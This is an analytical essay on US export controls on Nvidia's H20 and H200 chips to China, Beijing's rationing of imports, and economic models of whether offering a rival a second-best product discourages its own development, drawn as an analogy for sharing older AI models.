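The H20 is a cut-down variant that lost most of its arithmetic speed but kept its fast memory and links. The H200 became a lagged variant when Nvidia began selling its successor, Blackwell. It has its full arithmetic speed and can do about 6.7 times as much training work as an H20. Its extra memory also helps it run models. Nvidia claims the H200 is up to 1.9 times as fast as an H100 at running Llama 2, an open-weight model, but in that test the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only eight.

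A buyer of the H200 misses Nvidia's later improvements. A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia can join 72 of them with links twice as fast as the H200's. Such links could matter for a model like DeepSeek's V3, whose experts are spread over many chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the model could write at most 67 tokens a second for each user with ordinary 400-gigabit network cards between the chips, and at most about 1,200 with the 72-chip system. These are theoretical limits, and DeepSeek hadn't tested the faster system.

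For training, the H200's shortfall against Blackwell is much easier to work around than the H20's. A developer could match the arithmetic of one Blackwell chip with two or three H200s but would need about 15 H20s. For generating text, the H20 has 83 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth, so a company serving few users would lose little by using the H20. The H800's slow links were probably the easiest of these restrictions to overcome, because DeepSeek could hide much of the delay with software. Software can't restore the H20's missing arithmetic, although a more efficient model needs less of it.

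A developer that cut down its newest AI model for a rival would have to decide in advance which abilities mattered, as Nvidia and the US government did with chips. Washington first restricted chips with fast links to other chips, and DeepSeek found ways to manage with slow links. Washington then restricted chips with fast arithmetic, and the growth of reasoning models made memory bandwidth more important. A developer that shared an older model wouldn't have to guess, because the model would have none of the abilities that the newer one added. But the rival would get all of the older model's abilities intact.

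If the developer had only trained its newest model to refuse certain requests, a rival with the weights might restore the blocked abilities with a little more training, as people already do with open-weight models. An older model would lack the newer one's added abilities, so the rival would have to develop them itself.

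## Did China accept the H20 and H200, and did they slow its own chips?

Chinese technology companies wanted both chips, but their government discouraged them from buying the H20 and admitted only a small part of the H200s that Washington approved. With Russian fighters, the Chinese government both bought the Su-27 and paid for its replacement. With AI chips, internet companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent do much of the buying, while the state subsidises the Chinese equivalents and decides what may enter the country.

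### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia sold a lot of H20s before the Trump administration blocked them in April 2025. The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, a Reuters report from that August, puts H20 sales at $4.6 billion in Nvidia's first quarter. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 380,000 chips. The administration reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

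Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on American television in July that the United States wasn't selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, but that it wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Unlike Moscow, which had passed off its weaker weapons as the latest equipment, Lutnick told the buyer that the product was inferior and that the sale was meant to keep it dependent.

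About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its products had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways to access or control a chip remotely. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, so the suspicion had some basis even if the H20 had no such feature.

The regulator also informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to suspend new H20 orders, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, a Czech report that relays the Financial Times. The Financial Times had reported in August that senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Nvidia stopped making the H20 late that month.

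### The H200 offer

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding anything newer could slow China's push for chip independence. The reasoning for offering a rival an older AI model is very similar.

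Beijing rejected the H20 in August, and four months later Washington offered it the H200, which has almost seven times the arithmetic speed. Something similar happened with the countries that held out for the F-16. But Nvidia had been lobbying for months and the two governments were negotiating over trade, so Beijing's refusal may not be why Washington changed its policy.

The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026. It replaced a presumption that the department would refuse a licence with a review of each application. Financial Express lists the main conditions:

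- Nvidia could send China and Macau at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- The United States charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips arrived for testing.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip had to cross the Pacific twice to reach a buyer in China.

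Chinese officials had held emergency meetings in December. One proposal, reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), was to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. Another would have required them to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs.

Beijing's position then shifted several times. In January it agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, according to Reuters reporting cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. In March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting production. Nvidia had paused it because of slow American security reviews and Chinese hesitation, according to Business Standard. By May the United States had cleared ten buyers for up to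 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, and the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

Beijing decided to ration H200s. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training AI models, but that they should favour Chinese chips for running the models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports this and says total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

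ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 deliveries in August, when China was licensing imports case by case. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that much of each allowance had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run the chips.

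On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

The halt may not end the policy of selling older chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump, after meeting President Xi, suggested selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

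### How many chips arrived?

The best evidence on American approvals is a release of licensing records, which are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on 19 November, says companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* gives the exact number as 879,868 for December 2025 to May 2026. That total includes chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, puts Nvidia's share at almost 580,000.

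| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers asked Washington for permission | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Washington approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | early November 2026 |
| Several large internet companies had received | about 10,000 H200s each | early November 2026 |

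The US approved about a quarter of what the sellers asked for, and China was apparently willing to let in less than a quarter of the approved amount. The records list the large orders as "not shipped", but they cover approvals only up to May. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the committee in July that a very small number of shipments had begun, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

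The Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all 600,000 chips had been part of the $2.4 billion in sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, a third of the price of an H20. If Kessler was right about July, Nvidia can't have sold most of them in earlier quarters either. Either the stockpile was smaller than reported, Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of it as sold, or many of the chips had come through other channels.

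A large stockpile would help explain why Nvidia stopped shipping, since there was little point in sending more chips while Beijing was holding back the ones already there. But Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington over smuggling, and the Commerce Department had issued tougher rules the day before Kress spoke.

### What the companies wanted

Prices in China's unofficial market are good evidence of demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server there cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

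The H200 didn't satisfy demand for newer chips. Servers with eight Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan at the same time. A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice as much arithmetic as an H200, but buyers were paying over three times as much for it. The difference is partly due to its larger memory and faster links, and partly due to the risk of smuggling it.

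Prices rose further after Washington tightened its rules in November. An eight-chip server with the newest Blackwell chips cost about 22 million yuan ($3 million) in China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a repost that draws on the South China Morning Post. Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. One reseller in Shenzhen had run out of the Blackwell servers and could offer only older chips, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

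The companies also wanted weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The order was worth more than $35 billion at list price. It may not be filled, and Beijing had told companies in September 2025 to stop buying an earlier card of this kind. But its size suggests that Beijing's campaign against dependence had not persuaded the largest buyers.

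Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad. The 16 November rule restricted this, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same report describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips.

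So until that rule, a company that couldn't import H200s could use newer Nvidia chips in another country. Going without the H200 harmed it less than the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests, and didn't necessarily lead it to buy from a Chinese supplier.

The largest buyers wanted Nvidia's chips now, but they also wanted an alternative for later. Alibaba owns a chip designer, T-Head, and Tencent has invested in another, Enflame.

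### Why did Beijing hold them back?

One explanation is fear of dependence. In less than a year, Washington had blocked the H20, cleared it, demanded a share of the revenue and then offered a different chip on different terms. Even without Lutnick's remark, Chinese planners could see that they might be cut off. After a ban, a buyer keeps the chips it has but can't buy replacements or add more.

Developers also come to depend on Nvidia's software. Most AI developers use CUDA to write programs for Nvidia's chips, and the longer they do so, the more code they have to convert if they move to Huawei's Ascend chips. They also have to find new bugs and often accept slower results at first.

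But Beijing's approach looks more like protection of domestic manufacturers than worry about dependence alone. It was readier to admit the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips, which could already do that work. If Beijing had worried only about dependence, it should have been most careful about training, because a cut-off would do the most damage where China had no good substitute.

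The same reasoning helps explain why Beijing discouraged the H20 almost entirely but let in some H200s. The H20 was poor at training but fast at generating text, so it competed with Chinese chips for the work they were best suited to. The H200 could do that work too, but it also offered training capacity that Chinese suppliers couldn't match.

Fear of hidden functions is a weaker explanation for the rationing. Beijing reportedly worried, reasonably for a rival, that someone might tamper with H200s while they passed through the United States. But a government convinced that the chips were compromised would be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent install them on the mainland. It would also keep them out of government and military systems, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. That order also guaranteed business for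 Chinese manufacturers, so it could reflect either security fears or a wish to support domestic chipmakers.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes a trade truce in which China had suspended some restrictions on critical mineral exports and could reimpose them if the chip dispute got worse. Refusing an older chip might also have been a way to hold out for Blackwell. But CNA reports that China's account of the November summit didn't mention chips, which is odd if getting better ones was a main aim.

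Beijing's wish to protect domestic chipmakers and its wish to avoid depending on foreign ones explain most of what it did. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because countries usually reduce their dependence on a foreign supplier by protecting a domestic one. Bargaining may explain some of the timing. Reuters reported that changes on the American side triggered the guidance that made buyers pull back in May, though it was unclear what those changes were.

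### How many chips can China make?

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper limit.

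Huawei's main chip, the 910C, can do about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths as many as an H200. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong could therefore do about a quarter more arithmetic than all the 910Cs that Huawei, China's leading supplier, planned to make in 2026. If both figures are right, Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power for self-reliance by leaving those H200s in storage, which is some evidence that its policy was serious.

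The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese manufacturers increased their share of the AI chips shipped in China from about 30 percent in 2024 to about 40 percent in 2025. These figures count chips, so they overstate the Chinese share of computing power. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, but he was describing sales at that moment and had an interest in making the loss sound dramatic.

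Nvidia's accounts show the same decline. China brought in 12.5 percent of the company's revenue in the quarter before the H20 ban took full effect. In the quarter to October 2026, the licensed sales of $2.4 billion were about 2 percent of revenue. The 2 percent figure leaves out any other products Nvidia sold in China, and the company had also grown enormously between the two quarters.

Chinese manufacturers could have gained more with better-equipped factories. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's AI chips, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it prints some layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese memory companies are developing their own.

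Some of Huawei's apparent progress relied on silicon made in Taiwan. CSIS, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei through intermediaries. Each 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for up to a million chips. Part of Huawei's recent output therefore reflects a gap in American enforcement more than the capacity of Chinese factories, and Huawei can't count on getting another stockpile like it.

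Washington also tightened its rules on this route in November 2026, and Chinese companies now need an American licence to have TSMC or Samsung make advanced chips of their own design. Both manufacturers halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Chinese designers could hold a large market share and still lose some of their supply, because their chips may be made abroad.

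### Do American chips take customers from Chinese ones?

Supporters of the sales argue that Huawei loses a sale whenever a Chinese data centre buys an Nvidia chip. They say this leaves Chinese chipmakers with less money to invest in their next chip and fewer users, which makes them slower to find and fix problems in their software. Huang, who was also defending billions of dollars of his own company's sales, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market.

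Chinese officials considered tying H200 purchases to purchases of Chinese chips, which suggests they thought imports could hurt domestic chipmakers. Freedom Bunker also reports that China's technology giants, unable to buy from Nvidia, are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to Huawei, Enflame and T-Head. If they could buy from Nvidia again, they would probably move some of that spending back.

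Opponents reply that China is short of computing power and that Nvidia's chips relieve the shortage while China keeps developing its own. Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia sold there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said the H20 had played "a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported.

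Moolenaar's claim needs some care, because the H800 is a clearer example than the H20 of an American chip that helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model that made it famous, on H800s. The H20 could still have helped it serve users or train reasoning models, which generate a lot of text during training.

Which side is right depends largely on whether Chinese factories can sell all the chips they make. If Huawei has buyers for all of its chips, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. But if Huawei has unsold chips, a buyer may well choose an H200 instead of one of them.

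In 2025 and 2026, China was mostly in the first situation. The five-year-old A100 was still a reasonable fallback there, a sign that China had little computing power to spare. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, even though Nvidia sold the H20 in bulk until April. Cambricon started from a very low base, but the H20 clearly hadn't taken all of its customers.

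However, the shortage was mainly of good chips. Beijing had to order state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips and subsidised those that did, so some buyers presumably wouldn't have chosen them otherwise. Those buyers would have used Nvidia chips instead if they were available, even during a general shortage.

The effect could also grow as Chinese factories expand. A company deciding whether to build a new production line considers orders several years ahead, and a steady supply of H200s would make those orders less certain. This is the best argument that sales would slow China's chipmakers, but it depends on buyers trusting the supply to continue, and few Chinese companies would plan on that after the past two years.

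Imports might hold China back longest in making chips for training AI models. If the best Chinese laboratories train their models on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's only to run them, Huawei gets little practice supporting training, which is the hardest work. Imported Russian engines may have held back China's own engines in a similar way.

The H200s that arrived were probably too few to slow China's own chip industry much. Beijing would have had to admit far more for them to matter. For example, 200,000 would have matched the computing power of about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 40 percent of the number Huawei planned to make in 2026. But the reports describe several companies with about 10,000 H200s each, and even ten such companies would have had the equivalent of only about 130,000 910Cs. Smaller quantities also came through intermediaries.

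The H20 had a better chance of slowing Chinese manufacturers because Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of them before the April ban. But Chinese suppliers expanded in the same period, and their share of shipments rose. They might have expanded faster without the H20, though SMIC's equipment and the supply of memory would have limited the difference.

### The subsidies came before the controls

China began funding its own chip industry while it could still buy any Nvidia chip, years before the United States introduced general controls on AI chips in October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set targets for replacing imported components. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 that year.

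The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports the argument that American controls encourage China to develop its own technology, but also notes that China's wider policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as Chinese ones become more capable. Beijing's treatment of the H20 fits that description well, since foreign chips became less welcome at about the time Chinese chips became good enough to replace them for some uses.

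For eight years after setting up the first fund, China could buy the best American chips, and it kept funding its own chip industry anyway. This rules out the simplest case for sales, that China builds its own chips only because it can't buy American ones. It was therefore unlikely to stop because it could buy an older chip.

Access to Nvidia's chips did affect how many people used Chinese ones. While Nvidia could sell freely, it dominated the market, and Chinese companies had little reason to accept a weaker chip with unfamiliar software. The controls gave them a reason, and may also have made Beijing spend more. In May 2024 it set up a third chip fund with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two together, although it might have increased its spending anyway as AI became more important.

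Using data on many companies, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024) that when the United States restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls didn't target. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. These findings support Huang's warning that controls are costly for American companies and leave customers for others to serve, but they don't show that Chinese suppliers then innovated more.

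A study of a different export restriction comes closer to answering that question. Around 2010, China limited its exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and many other products. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), by Laura Alfaro and colleagues, found that innovation then increased outside China in the industries that used these metals most. Restricting a supply can therefore lead buyers to develop alternatives.

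But the rare earth buyers could use less of a metal or find a substitute. China's chipmakers have a harder problem because the controls also cover the machines and memory they need to make a replacement. A restriction can increase the reward for innovating while making innovation more difficult, so the rare earth result probably overstates how much chip controls alone would spur it.

It is also hard to find a fair comparison for China's chip industry. Any difference between companies that lost access to American technology and similar ones that didn't would reflect both Washington's restrictions and the extra money and orders Beijing gives the restricted companies. The H200's effect is even harder to measure, because China let in so few of the chips, and for only a few months.

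Beijing's import controls also make the H200 a less useful precedent for sharing older AI models. Tencent and ByteDance might have bought far more H200s if they had been free to, and Huawei might then have lost some of the customers it needed. Beijing could prevent this because customs officers can stop shipments of chips. Foreign AI models would be harder to keep out, because people can use them through proxies or copy their weights without going through customs.

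## When does selling a second-best product discourage a rival's own development?

Taiwan cut its fighter programme once it could import better aircraft, while China kept funding its own chip development during years of unrestricted imports. Economists have studied a similar choice in business, where a firm decides whether to license its technology to a company that might otherwise invent something better. Their models concern companies that want profit, so they show clearly when licensing discourages a rival's development but leave out much of what governments want.

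### Why sellers damage their own products

In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that was 50 percent slower than its standard one. An American magazine discovered that the two were identical except for a few chips IBM had added to slow down the cheaper one, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017).

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) explains deliberately downgrading a product as price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they will pay. It also shows that this can leave nobody worse off. Suppose an office would pay 100 for a printer and a student would pay 40. A seller with only one kind of printer earns most by charging 100, so the student doesn't buy one. If the seller slows some printers down, so that a slow one is worth 35 to the office and 30 to the student, it can charge 30 for the slow printer and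 95 for the fast one. The office still has no reason to switch to the slow one. Ignoring production costs, the seller takes 125 instead of 100, the office saves 5 and the student gets a printer.

The damage has to affect features that demanding buyers care about. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, shows that the method isn't profitable if every buyer values the damaged version at the same fraction of the full one. If the slow printer were worth 75 percent of the fast one to every buyer, the office would value it at 75. The seller would have to cut the fast printer's price to 55 to stop the office from switching, and would take only 85 in total. McAfee's ideal damaged product has the basic functions that undemanding buyers need and as little as possible that demanding buyers would pay extra for.

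An ordinary seller downgrades a product so that demanding buyers won't settle for it. A rival able to build its own version is a demanding buyer, so a leader will find it hard to satisfy that rival with a downgraded product. The published limits on the F-X fighters made them unattractive to air forces that thought they could get an F-16. A supplier of weapons or AI has a further reason to weaken its exports, since the buyer might use them against it, but the features it most wants to remove are often the ones a rival most wants.

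Buyers can sometimes restore features that the seller disabled. Sharp sold a DVD player whose remote control had a plastic cover hiding the button needed to play European discs, and owners cut a hole in the cover to reach the button. A rival might similarly restore disabled abilities in an AI model that its developer had only trained to refuse requests.

### Licensing as a way to prevent research

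Gallini's *Deterrence by market sharing* (1984) models an established firm facing a possible competitor that could pay for research and might find a better technology than the established firm's. Research is the competitor's only way into the market unless the established firm licenses its technology to it. A licence already earns the competitor something, so research is then worth only the extra profit that a better technology would bring. If the licence is generous enough, the competitor doesn't do the research. The established firm gives up part of its market but no longer risks losing most of it, and together the two firms save the cost of the research.

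The case for offering a rival an older AI model is much like Gallini's, except that Gallini's firm shares the technology it uses itself. In *The quality of licensed technology*, Rockett (1990) lets the licensor choose both the technology's age and the royalty, a fee on the licensee's output. A high royalty gives the licensee a reason to copy the technology and stop paying. A newer technology makes the licence more attractive but also makes the licensee a stronger competitor. The licensor therefore has to set the age and the royalty together. For an AI leader, charging less could partly substitute for sharing a newer model.

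A supplier that offers an older product isn't always trying to hold the buyer back. Rockett also points out that if the quality of the newest technology is uncertain, a licensor may prefer to license an older one because the licensor can then give the licensee less of the profit.

The licensor can also choose whom to license. *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (Rockett, 1990) describes a patent holder with two possible competitors, one strong and one weak. By licensing the weak one before the patent expires, the patent holder can fill the market with weak competition and stay dominant for longer. A state could try something similar by supplying its rival's potential customers. If American AI models already served Brazil and the Gulf states, Chinese developers would have fewer customers abroad to pay for their next models. But they would still have their home market, and Beijing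 could fund a programme that exported nothing.

Gallini and Winter's *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (1985) found that in a market with two firms, the possibility of licensing discourages research when one firm's production costs are much lower than the other's, but encourages it when their costs are close. When the gap is large, the better firm can license its technology at the start and spare the other the expense of catching up. Firms with similar costs have more reason to do research, because whoever makes the next advance can also earn money by licensing it to the other. China's AI developers are close behind the American ones, so access to older American models may not reduce their research. The result only partly applies, though, because licensing encourages research only if the firm that makes the next advance is willing to sell it to its rival.

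A licensor may also help its licensee become a competitor. The economist Jay Pil Choi examined one remedy, the grant-back clause, which requires a licensee to share its improvements with the licensor. Critics argue that these clauses make the licensee less keen to do research. That would suit a leader trying to slow its rival down, but a rival state would be unlikely to share its improvements, and the leader would struggle to detect any it kept secret.

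### A leader that shares has to move faster

*A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) examines the consequences for the leader. An advanced region, the North, invents every new product, and the South learns to make each one after a delay. The North can pay higher wages because nobody else can yet make its newest products.

Two rates determine how large the North's advantage is. Let *i* be the number of new products each year as a fraction of all existing products, and let *t* be the fraction of the North's exclusive products that the South learns to make each year. In the long run, the North's exclusive products settle at this share of the total:

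i / (i + t)

If the North's rate of invention and *t* are both 10 percent, the North alone can make half of all products. If sharing raises *t* to 20 percent, the North's share falls to a third unless it also doubles its rate of invention. Russia hoped to stay ahead of Chinese copying of its fighters by inventing faster, but failed.

Krugman's model takes the rates of innovation and technology transfer as given, and the South in it never invents anything. The model can therefore show how much faster a leader has to innovate if its technology spreads more quickly, but not whether a rival would cut its own research after receiving an older product.

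### When would a rival stop building?

A small illustrative model makes Gallini's argument more precise. A rival can spend C on its own programme, which has probability p of producing a product worth V. A leader offers the rival a shared product worth s, net of its price. The leader may later cut off supply, with probability c, so the offer is worth s(1 − c) on average. The rival can accept the offer and develop its own product at the same time.

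If the rival only buys, it gets s(1 − c). If it also builds and fails, it still has the shared product but has spent C. If it succeeds, it uses its own product instead, so its gain from success isn't the whole of V but the difference between V and s(1 − c). The rival gets this gain with probability p and pays C in any case. It therefore stops building only when p times the gain is no more than C. Dividing by p and rearranging gives:

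s(1 − c) ≥ V − C/p

If a development attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, each success costs C/p on average. For example, if an attempt costs 30 and works 60 percent of the time, a success costs 50 on average. To discourage the rival from developing its own product, the shared product has to be worth at least as much as the rival's own product minus that average cost.

With V = 100, C = 30 and p = 0.6, the threshold is 100 − 30/0.6 = 50. A secure offer worth 60 stops the programme because success would gain the rival only 40 more, and a 60 percent chance of gaining 40 is worth 24, less than the cost of 30. A 25 percent risk that the supply will be cut off lowers the offer's value to 45, which is below the threshold, so the rival continues the programme.

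Access to the product could also help the rival's engineers. If it raises p to 0.8, a success costs 37.5 on average and the threshold rises to 62.5. The offer worth 60 then fails to discourage development, even if the supply is completely secure.

These two failures roughly match the two main ways of sharing an AI model. A rival that relies on API access is at greater risk of being cut off, while giving it the weights probably does more to help its engineers, so a leader that fixes one problem tends to make the other worse.

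Access to the shared product might even lead a rival to start a programme it otherwise wouldn't. If p were only 0.25, building would return 25 on average and cost 30, so a rival without access wouldn't try. If access raised p to 0.8, building would be worthwhile, even though the rival would already have a product worth 60.

A second supplier can make the leader's offer more effective. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri 1999) argues that when several firms own competing technologies, competition leads them to license, even to potential competitors. Suppose the rival can fall back on another supplier's product, worth 40, if the leader cuts it off. The risky offer is then worth 45 plus a quarter of 40, or 55, and the rival once again stops building. Taiwan was in a similar position in 1992, when it could buy fighters from both the United States and France. In AI, the fallback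 could be an open-weight model that the rival has already downloaded.

| Situation | Value of the offer | Threshold | Does the rival stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure supply | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 25 percent cut-off risk | 45 | 50 | No |
| Secure supply, but access raises p to 0.8 | 60 | 62.5 | No |
| 25 percent cut-off risk, with a fallback worth 40 | 55 | 50 | Yes |

The leader could do better by making the rival choose between buying and building. The rival's own programme is worth 60 − 30 = 30 on average, so any offer worth more than 30 would persuade it to buy, including the one with a 25 percent cut-off risk. But the leader would have to check that the rival had stopped building, which is much easier with a fighter factory than with a group of researchers and a data centre.

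### What governments want besides the product

Wilson's *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* calls deterrence in markets only "a partial analogy" for deterrence between states. Each of the main differences between the two makes a second-best offer less likely to stop a rival's programme.

Governments value autonomy. South Korea, for example, wanted a fighter whose weapons it could choose itself, and the F-35 couldn't offer that. If a rival would pay an extra 20 for a product that nobody else controls, V rises to 120 and the threshold rises to 70.

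A government may also fund a programme at a loss because it values the engineers, factories or votes that come with it. If those benefits are worth 30 to the government even when the programme fails, they offset its whole cost. Only an offer worth at least V could then persuade the government to stop.

Multiplying the product's value by the chance of a cut-off understates the risk to a rival, because the supplier is most likely to stop supply when the rival needs the product most. Suppose half of the shared product's value comes from having it in a confrontation with the supplier. If the supplier would certainly cut it off then, the offer is worth 30 instead of 60, even if a confrontation is unlikely.

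In the model, the shared product has a fixed value, but a military rival cares about its relative position, so the product is worth less to it whenever the supplier's own product improves. A rival that depends on the supplier's older product also stays behind, whereas its own programme gives it some chance of getting ahead. Status also makes a second-best product less attractive. Air forces rejected a good Northrop fighter because it was labelled second-class.

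A state also contains many firms with different interests. In Gallini's model, the firm that gains from the licence is the one that would have done the research. But in China, Tencent gains from an imported chip while Huawei would build the alternative, so satisfying Tencent doesn't make Huawei want to stop developing its own chips.

These complications all concern how high the threshold is, but governments can also cut a programme back without cancelling it, as Taiwan did when it halved its fighter order. A programme that survives an offer may still lose funding and engineers because of it.

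### India's Cray and the PARAM

India's supercomputers are a good test case because India sought an American machine, got a weaker one and soon built its own. India was non-aligned, neither an ally nor a rival of the United States, and it bought Soviet arms. It had many capable engineers but little experience of building fast computers.

In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer for weather forecasting and asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In November 1987 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked whether American reluctance had forced India to accept the smaller, single-processor X-MP/14. The minister answered that Washington had agreed to release the X-MP/14 but didn't consider the X-MP/24 "releasable" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). He said the smaller machine met India's needs and used the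 same technology and identical processors. The two governments had also agreed to consult regularly, so that later exports would reflect new technology and India's growing abilities.

The X-MP/14 was an unusually straightforward cut-down variant, with half the processors and no other obvious downgrade. The minister had to defend the purchase, so his claim that the machine was good enough deserves some caution. But the claim is plausible for weather forecasting, where a smaller machine mostly means a slower or coarser forecast.

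The conditions of sale were harder for India to accept than the missing processor. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States sold the machine "grudgingly" and kept it under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994. In one respect this was closer to API access than to an arms sale, since the supplier could watch how the buyer used the product.

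India decided in 1987 to develop its own supercomputer, and in August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with a three-year budget of 375 million rupees, or about $12 million. According to Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, C-DAC started almost from scratch and chose to connect many cheap processors instead of designing a very fast one. It built a 64-processor prototype in about two years and showed it at a conference in Zurich in 1990. The full 256-processor machine, the PARAM 8000, was ready in August 1991, on time and within budget.

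The PARAM's theoretical peak was 1,000 megaflops, or a billion calculations a second, but real programs ran at only 100 to 200 megaflops. A single processor of the Cray X-MP, the model India had bought, had a peak of a little over 200 megaflops and was easier to use well because programmers didn't have to divide a problem into 256 parts. The PARAM was roughly comparable to the Cray for some work and probably worse for much of the rest. Still, India took about four years to get that far, while China needed 17 years to field its own equivalent of the Su-27.

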